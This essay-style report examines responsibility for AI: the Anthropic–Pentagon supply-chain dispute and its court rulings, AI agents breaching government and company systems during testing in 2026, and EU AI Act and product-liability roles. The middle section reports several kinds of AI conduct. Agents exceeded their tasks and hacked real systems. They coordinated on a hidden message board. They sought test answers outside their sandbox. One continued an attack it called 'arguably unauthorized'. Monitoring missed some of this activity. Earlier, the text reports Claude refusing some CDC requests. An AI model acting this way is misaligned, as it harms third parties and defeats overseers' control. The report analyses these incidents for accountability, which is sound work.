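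The department also feared that Claude could fail at a critical moment. Soldiers in battle can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide whether an operation is within the terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the inquiry to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. The government also cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic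 helped fix the problem. Nobody has shown that Anthropic acted with malice, but even a well-meant refusal in combat could get people killed.

Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions. He said the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). On this view, Anthropic was declining certain work in advance, as a surgeon may decline an operation she considers unsafe. The department could hire someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. This argument is convincing as long as there are good alternatives, and Hegseth said there were many. If Claude were the only model good enough for an essential task, Anthropic's refusal would be much closer to a veto.

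The democratic argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Voters can roughly judge a war by its results, but they may never learn of a secret programme that watches them, including the journalists and opposition politicians who might expose it. That is a good reason for Congress to write clearer rules, but only a partial reason to let a company write them, since nobody elected Anthropic to protect Americans' privacy either.

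Anthropic responded to the concern about sudden failure by saying that it can't access, alter or shut down Claude on a classified system. The government had first claimed that it could, but dropped that claim and relied instead on Anthropic's power to change each new version. The government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*.

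The department can test a new version before using it. It would easily find a restriction that Anthropic had announced, because a tester only has to make the forbidden request. A hidden fault is harder to find. If the fault affected one request in 100,000, the department would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of catching it. But every developer's models have this problem, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model.

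Lin concluded that only "trust" was left. The government said it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Public criticism is poor evidence of secret sabotage, because a company that planned to disable the military's software would have good reason to keep quiet and sign the contract.

### What the courts decided

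Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | A 2018 law on the security of federal purchases |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may "manipulate" a product, even with good motives |
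| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the government acted | Yes, a chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation cancelled, and Trump's order blocked | Designation stands |

The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The majority accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law it was applying depends on what a supplier does. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

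The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and noted that immediately afterwards officials were still pursuing a contract and saying "we are very close here". The D.C. majority reasoned that the department had worked with Anthropic through years of similar advocacy and acted only when the company refused the new term. The courts may differ partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also had to consider Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, which is hard to explain as protecting military software. The designation in the Washington case covers only work for the department.

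Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law covered deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

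Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but no decision was known by late November. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). For now, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department but can use it for other customers.

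Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could have stopped buying from Anthropic without punishing it. The D.C. majority let the department exclude a supplier over its limits but didn't order Anthropic to remove them. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, a court might have had to decide whether the government can force a developer to sell a model for a use the developer considers unsafe. By the end of July, a defence bill in Congress included a ban on designating American companies as supply chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Under that ban, the department and its suppliers would still have to negotiate each limit.

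### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the action against Anthropic. In July it published principles stating that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used "for mass domestic surveillance", "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or "for high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These appear to be Anthropic's two limits plus a third, on automated decisions.

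This is hard for the Pentagon to explain if limits on use were its only objection. In November, Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk because of its terms. He said they ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)), although the court record describes only the two narrower limits. Lin's findings suggest that the department may have objected more to Anthropic's public resistance than to its terms.

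Another possibility is that the two companies' contracts let different people decide what the limits mean. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and Hegseth told Anthropic that its rivals would never hold "any veto power". Suppose a contract forbids "mass" surveillance and the department wants to track 50,000 people who attended protests. If the department decides what "mass" means, the limit is little more than a promise to restrain itself, whereas if the supplier decides, the department has much more reason to worry about losing the software. OpenAI's published summary doesn't show which arrangement it accepted.

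### Responsibility without visibility

Even a supplier with the final say on permitted uses can't apply its limits to uses it doesn't know about. The software that monitors Anthropic's commercial models can sometimes intervene, but on Claude Gov it only gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin's order describes the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technically.

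Training can't fully replace the contract's limits. Claude might refuse an open request to spy on every American, but an analyst could ask it to match 500 names with addresses, and a colleague could ask it to summarise 500 people's social media posts. Each request looks like office work, and only someone who saw thousands of them together would recognise mass surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a model can't recognise a phishing email from its text.

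Before delivery, Anthropic can verify how accurate a model is on Anthropic's own tests, what it refuses, which version was supplied and what the customer agreed to. After delivery, Anthropic depends on the department, a contractor or a journalist to learn how the model is used. An auditor with a security clearance could help by reading the risk scores and a sample of prompts, then telling Anthropic only whether the model's use had stayed within the limits. The report would not have to reveal any operation, but Anthropic could place little trust in it if the department could dismiss the auditor for writing it.

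Blame is the hardest of the four senses of responsibility to apply to a developer when a customer secretly breaks the developer's terms, because the developer may have been unable to foresee or stop the breach. In this respect, Claude on a classified network is more like a pen than Grok was, since xAI handled every request on its own computers. But Anthropic is still responsible for what it decides before delivery. If Anthropic believed that Claude could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer and sold it for autonomous weapons anyway, the company could not excuse a mistaken strike by saying that it never saw the strike happen.

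A contractual limit is therefore worth having even when the developer can't enforce it. It warns the military of a weakness, so officers who ignore it can't claim they didn't know about it. The warning may also affect liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over defective designs, provided they had told the government about dangers it didn't know of. The government must also have approved reasonably precise specifications, which may be hard to show for a general-purpose model.

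Anthropic would have to decide again with each new version of Claude whether to supply it. If credible reports showed that the department was using Claude to watch ordinary Americans, Anthropic could not recall the copy it had delivered, but it would share the blame if it then supplied a better one. Anthropic's control over new versions makes it partly responsible for how the military uses them. The D.C. majority treated that same control as a reason to exclude the company.

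## Agents that exceeded their instructions: the 2026 breaches

In the Pentagon dispute, both sides worried about what people might tell Claude to do. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website although nobody had told it to. The model was working as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. OpenAI was the developer, the operator and, in effect, the user, because the agent was running in the company's own training and testing.

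### The Medicare portal

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it tried and failed to reach non-public data at one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it opened both public and internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, says that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

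The portal holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor. But a human researcher who did the same thing to finish a report could expect to lose her job and perhaps be contacted by the police.

### Eighty-three days

OpenAI didn't notice the break-in for almost eight weeks. It discovered the breach while reviewing billions of old training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. It waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an address kept for security tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Albanese made it public on 24 September.

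Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. When asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had considered it a technical matter for their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

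Waiting did not make the notice accurate, though it can be sensible to wait for the facts. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Anews reports that the company's public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. Services Australia could also have examined its own records during those 29 days if it had known there was anything to look for.

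OpenAI moved much faster over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share models and code. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. The attack was more serious, which may explain part of the difference. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, so OpenAI's involvement might well have come out anyway. Services Australia, by contrast, didn't know that anything had happened. Voluntary disclosure is least dependable when the victim is unaware of the incident, which is also when the victim most needs it. In another case, OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' activity on a German wiki, and two independent researchers found two months of it by searching the open web (Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*).

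In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had told the October hearing they would welcome such a rule.

If the law had required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the break-in, so a reporting rule needs a duty to monitor alongside it. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

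### Hugging Face and the other companies

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July were taking a hacking test. Unlike the Medicare agent, they were supposed to attack something, but only a practice target in a closed environment. Instead, they looked for the test's answers outside that environment. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

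People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board.

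OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). Outsiders therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own report for what its staff knew in May and June.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during testing, and Google's Gemini broke into several systems (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*). Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems before release. Some of the companies cited a testing contractor's misconfiguration.

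Wrong settings explain some breaches better than others. If a test tells a model to attack a practice company and the wrong settings lead it to a real one, the model may have done roughly what it was told. In that case, the people who made the mistake are easy to identify. The company that hired the contractor shares the blame, because it could have checked that the test was sealed off before starting it. But a wrong setting can't explain the Medicare breach, because a question about skin medicines never calls for breaking into anything.

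### What a check on users would have found

Several of the safeguards in earlier cases are meant to detect bad intentions. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should refuse a user who signals an illicit purpose, and OpenAI asks applicants to Trusted Access for Cyber who they are and what work they do. The Medicare task would have passed these checks, because OpenAI's own staff were asking an innocent question about public spending. The Hugging Face test would have passed too, because the testers had permission to run it and were trying to find out what the models could do so that OpenAI could choose suitable safeguards.

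A use-level assessment also covers safeguards, and it would have found a problem there because both sets of agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. One expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* says that a system may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change, and that evaluators have to look at everything an agent does on the way to its goal. Giving a new agent to only a few people at first, as OpenAI later did with its long-running model, helps only if someone is watching what the agent does.

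The difficulty of the task seems to have mattered more than who set it. The hacking test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. The Medicare agent also broke in only after failing to get the figures in permitted ways. An honest user with a hard question may therefore be more likely to set off a break-in than a malicious user with an easy one.

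### Is anybody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias foresaw the difficulty long before there were agents like these. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a particular act of a machine that goes on learning, including the people who built it.
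3. So nobody is responsible for the act.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. He wasn't trying to excuse companies.

The claim about foresight is true of the exact act, since nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead an agent to that portal on that morning. But people are often responsible for harm they couldn't have predicted in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned.

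The same distinction applies to agents, and it is clearer when there are many runs. Suppose one run in ten million ends in a break-in. Nobody can predict which run will, and whoever starts a given run can be almost sure it will be harmless. But in a billion independent runs, the expected number of break-ins is 100, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. A company that runs agents on this scale can foresee that some will break in somewhere.

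This assumes the company has some idea of the rate, and OpenAI may not have had one before June. It did know that systems trained on rewards often find unintended ways to earn them. Its report mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. That behavior is very different from hacking a government, and the sightings in late May came only about three weeks before the Medicare breach. It is fair to say that OpenAI should have foreseen some kind of trespass in June, but the case is much stronger for July, after the alert and the outage.

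The claim about control has a similar weakness. Nobody steered the agents from one step to the next, and OpenAI says "no human directed" their acts. But an owner whose dog slips its lead is still responsible for the lead, even though she no longer directs the dog. OpenAI's staff chose the tasks and the safeguards, and they could have stopped the test on 27 June. The security specialist Jessica Hebenstreit said that the report revealed a "lack of controls that could have prevented this" (IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026)).

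OpenAI also had some influence over the agents' tendencies. In one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools weren't working, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. No one intended that, but developers choose what to reward and can check what agents are learning as a result. A learning system's behaviour therefore results partly from decisions that people can examine and change, a point that Matthias's argument tends to obscure.

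Part of the responsibility gap remains when we look for an individual to blame. One team had seen the message board in May, the staff on call in June had judged a single alert, and the leaders in July hadn't heard about the board. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be seriously at fault. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it was familiar in government departments long before machine learning existed. OpenAI can reduce the problem by naming someone who receives all such reports and has the power to stop a run.

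A careful developer might also face a completely new kind of failure without warning. Matthias would then be right that nobody is to blame. But he also applied his conclusion to liability, where it is weaker because the law often makes people pay even when they are not at fault. For example, the keeper of an escaped tiger usually has to compensate the people it injures, however good the cage was.

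### Could the agent be responsible?

Another way to close the gap is to hold the agent itself responsible. Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that anything able to make its own decisions is responsible for them. Whoever receives a request can decline it, so responsibility lies "downstream", with the one who accepts and acts. On this view, the agent is responsible for the break-in because it chose to commit it, even though OpenAI set the task.

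Some of the Hugging Face agents' written reasoning seems to support him. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but continued because it might lead to a solution. A person who wrote that would have little defence, but it is much less clear whether the words show that a model understood anything about permission.

Taken literally, Burgess's principle also has the awkward consequence of making the Medicare portal responsible for letting the agent in, because the portal was downstream of the agent's requests. Weak security may be a fault, but it doesn't excuse the intrusion.

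It is also hard to say which agent would be responsible. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents refused certain tasks on ethical grounds and others carried on in their place. Many of them were copies of one model, so penalizing the model would equally penalize the copies that refused.

Even if these problems have answers, the victims would still need a remedy. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes four remedies identified in earlier research: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. An agent owns nothing, so it can't pay for Services Australia's investigation. OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This protects other people, but it is more like recalling a product than punishing an offender.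 Only OpenAI can make the changes to training and monitoring that would prevent a repeat.

Cranefield and Oren think that software agents could usefully explain their actions and improve after being held to account. Such explanations could plausibly help, since the agents' own messages are among the best evidence of what happened at Hugging Face. But an agent trained to avoid penalties might learn to hide what it did. In any case, Burgess leaves "ultimate responsibility" with the agent's owner, so OpenAI would have to answer for the breaches on his view too.

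### "The AI did it" as a defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would conflict with this rule.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that this caused its losses. OpenAI could dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that someone else was partly at fault, such as a contractor or Hugging Face itself. So OpenAI couldn't use Matthias's conclusion as a defence, but it could still offer evidence for his premise about foresight. That evidence might be hard to produce, given the warnings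 on record from May and June.

The rule also covers businesses that merely use an agent. A small firm whose bookkeeping agent broke into a supplier's system couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own either, although it would know far less than the developer about how the agent might behave. Its best defence would be that it took reasonable care and that the developer was at fault. Dividing responsibility between the two is a matter for wider laws on each party's role.

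AB 316 does not affect criminal law. An AI agent's autonomy may matter more there, because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access. Australia's federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not opened an investigation. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

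The government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the break-in, so they could concentrate on decisions such as the one on 27 June to let a test continue. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and a new offence would not normally apply to events in June 2026.

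## Laws and proposals that divide responsibility by role

The offence Australia is considering would apply to developers. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to prevent harm to the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product causes harm anyway.

A developer sells an office assistant built on its general-purpose model. A clinic buys the assistant, gives it the clinic's name and sets it up to advise nurses on doses, which it does well for months. Then the developer updates the model. The next morning, a nurse asks how much of a liquid drug to give a patient who needs 10 milligrams. The liquid contains 5 milligrams per millilitre, so the right answer is 2 millilitres, but the assistant now confuses the units and says 10. The nurse gives the patient 10 millilitres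 without checking, five times the right dose, and he spends two weeks in intensive care.

### Provider and deployer

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Software that recommends doses would probably count as one of those devices.

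The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's safety requirements before releasing it, and then monitor how it performs. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

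*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the deployer's duties require care rather than results. For example, a clinic must have a monitoring system, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no patient will be harmed. The paper treats the duty to suspend a risky system as the exception, because that duty is absolute.

The nurse has no duties of her own under these rules. The clinic is the deployer, and the Act covers her mainly by requiring the clinic to train and support her. She would also have no deployer's duties if she asked a chatbot at home about her own child's medicine, because the Act exempts purely personal use (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

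### When the clinic becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The clinic did the last of these when it turned an office assistant into a dosing adviser. It would therefore need to have the chatbot assessed, document how it works and monitor it. The developer would no longer count as the provider of that system. Few clinics could manage this, so they would probably be pushed towards buying a dosing tool from a specialist company, which would then be the provider. That seems a reasonable aim, since somebody ought to test such a tool before nurses use it.

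The rule's treatment of information sharing is harder to defend. The developer must normally give the new provider technical documents, access for testing, and an account of the model's known limitations and failure modes. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so one sentence in the developer's terms could leave the clinic with all the provider's duties and no right to this help.

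Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for it, covering the information and access the provider needs. The clinic could rely on this rule, but it would have to ask for special terms from a company with perhaps millions of customers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

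### What the Omnibus postponed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates. For uses such as hiring and law enforcement, the duties move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which would probably include the clinic's chatbot, they move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duty to monitor a system after release is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too.

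The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. If the overdose happened at the end of 2026, this weaker duty would be most of what the clinic owed the nurse under the Act.

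Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and it is hard to blame a clinic for not meeting a standard that doesn't exist yet. But some older systems may be exempt permanently. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties apply to a high-risk system already in use when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that starts using its chatbot in 2027 might never have to comply, as long as the chatbot's design doesn't change significantly.

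The developer's duties as the maker of a general-purpose model are already in force. It must document how it trained and tested the model and inform those who build on it. Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic because the developer can't describe the risks of a use it doesn't know about.

### Who pays for a bad update

The new compensation rules start sooner, with the revised Product Liability Directive applying to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for countries to put it into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would depend on the existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

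The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that carelessness with an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. A claim that the clinic supervised its nurses badly therefore still depends on national negligence law.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts have yet to settle that point in cases such as *Raine*. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data, so it would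 not have helped the Munich publishers.

The directive also excludes information from its definition of a product, so the developer might argue that the wrong dose was only information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the directive counts AI systems as products and the fault is in the software that produced the answer. But no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

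Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. So the developer can't avoid liability by showing that the model gave correct doses on the day the clinic bought it.

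The developer would lose the same defence if the model had confused units from the start and the developer knew how to repair it but didn't, because the directive also covers a lack of updates needed to keep a product safe. If the developer had offered the repair and the clinic had stayed on the old version, the developer would have a much stronger case, since the directive's introduction excuses a manufacturer when the owner doesn't install an update. Operators therefore take a risk when they keep a fixed version while testing the next one, although this is otherwise a sensible way to manage change.

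The clinic may also be liable as a manufacturer. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, as a manufacturer. If product safety law doesn't define which modifications are substantial, a change qualifies when it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and increases the risk or changes the hazard. Turning an office assistant into a dosing adviser probably meets both conditions. But if the developer had authorised the medical use, the modification would be within its control and it would remain responsible for the result. If the clinic had bought a finished dosing tool and merely used it, the patient could sue the clinic only under national law.

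### Who can blame whom

If both the developer and the clinic are liable, the patient can claim his whole loss from either, and whichever pays can then try to recover the other's share. Suppose he has lost €200,000 and a court puts the clinic's contribution at 70% and the developer's at 30%. If the clinic is bankrupt, he can still collect the full €200,000 from the developer, not just its €60,000 share.

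Under the directive, neither of them can pay the patient less by blaming the nurse, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, so the patient might receive less if he had consulted the chatbot himself and ignored an obvious warning. But the directive's introduction says that warnings can't make a defective product safe, and that manufacturers have to expect users to lose concentration sometimes. A contract can't limit what an injured person receives either, so a cap like the $100 in Anthropic's consumer terms would not affect such a claim.

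A component maker isn't liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product, so the developer's best defence is that the clinic designed a dangerous product around a sound component. The developer would say that its model was a good office assistant and that nobody at the company had suggested using it for drug doses. The patient could reply that the chatbot gave correct doses until the night of the update. That is good evidence that the update caused the overdose but weaker evidence of a defect, because the directive says that a product isn't defective merely because a better version came before or after it.

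It would help the developer less to say that nobody could have predicted the error. The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, and somebody could probably have found this fault by asking the updated model a few hundred dosing questions. (California's AB 316 rules out the related excuse that the AI acted autonomously.)

The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only needs to show that a defect was likely and that it probably caused his injury. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Because of the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to the chatbot until August 2028, so the patient can't point to a breach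 of them before then, although he might be able to use the medical device rules instead.

The size of an update may also decide which law applies. A product on the market before the directive's start date stays under the 1985 law unless somebody later modifies it substantially. The AI Act's application to older high-risk systems similarly depends on whether their design has changed significantly. The directive's test seems better because it is based on how a change affects risk. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and the update might not have counted as significant under a test based only on design.

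### Knowledge in one place, control in another

Reed and colleagues explain why dividing duties by role is so difficult. Regulation usually assumes that whoever is responsible for a risk knows about it and can control it. In an AI supply chain, different parties hold different pieces of the necessary knowledge, as they do in the clinic case:

| | Knows | Doesn't know | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
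| Developer | What it updated, and how the tests went | That nurses use the model for doses | The model |
| Clinic | How its nurses use the chatbot | What the update altered | The chatbot's instructions, the staffing, and whether to use it at all |
| Nurse | The patient and the prescription | That there was an update | Whether to give the dose |

Some of the gaps exist because companies keep information confidential. In other cases a supplier doesn't realise it has created a risk, or the risk arises only when two companies' work is combined. The clinic's instructions might have been harmless until the model began handling units differently, a change that might itself have been harmless in an office, so both choices could have been reasonable. A general duty to share information would not easily fix update opacity, because the developer may not know which of its changes matters to a nurse.

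Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, but would also hold its suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which supplies AI systems, helped fund the research. A supplier would benefit from leaving primary responsibility with the user organisation, but not from being held to account itself, so the funding is not much of a reason to discount the recommendation.

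Regulators already refuse to accept an organisation's ignorance of how its model works as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because the tax authority had chosen to use the system and act on its results.

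The paper is mainly about systems that act by themselves, whereas the clinic's chatbot only gives advice. For systems that only advise, Reed and colleagues think that the usual responsibilities still apply and that the organisation has to use training and procedures to stop staff from approving whatever the software suggests. If the chatbot could set an infusion pump directly, the nurse, who was the only person in the table who knew what the patient needed, might never see the dose.

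For systems that act, they recommend technical limits on what the AI can do. A pump that could not deliver more than 4 millilitres of this drug without a second person's approval would have prevented the overdose. It would have worked even if no one at the clinic knew about the update, which is a great advantage when information is so poorly shared.

### Who keeps checking

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Much of that data has to come from deployers, who see the system's mistakes.

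A single clinic would be slow to notice a bad update. Suppose its nurses ask 40 dosing questions a day and check one answer in ten, and the update has raised the error rate to 3%. They check four answers a day, so on average they will catch the first error after about eight days. By then they will have followed about nine wrong answers. If 100 such clinics reported the errors they caught to the same place, about 12 reports would arrive on the first day.

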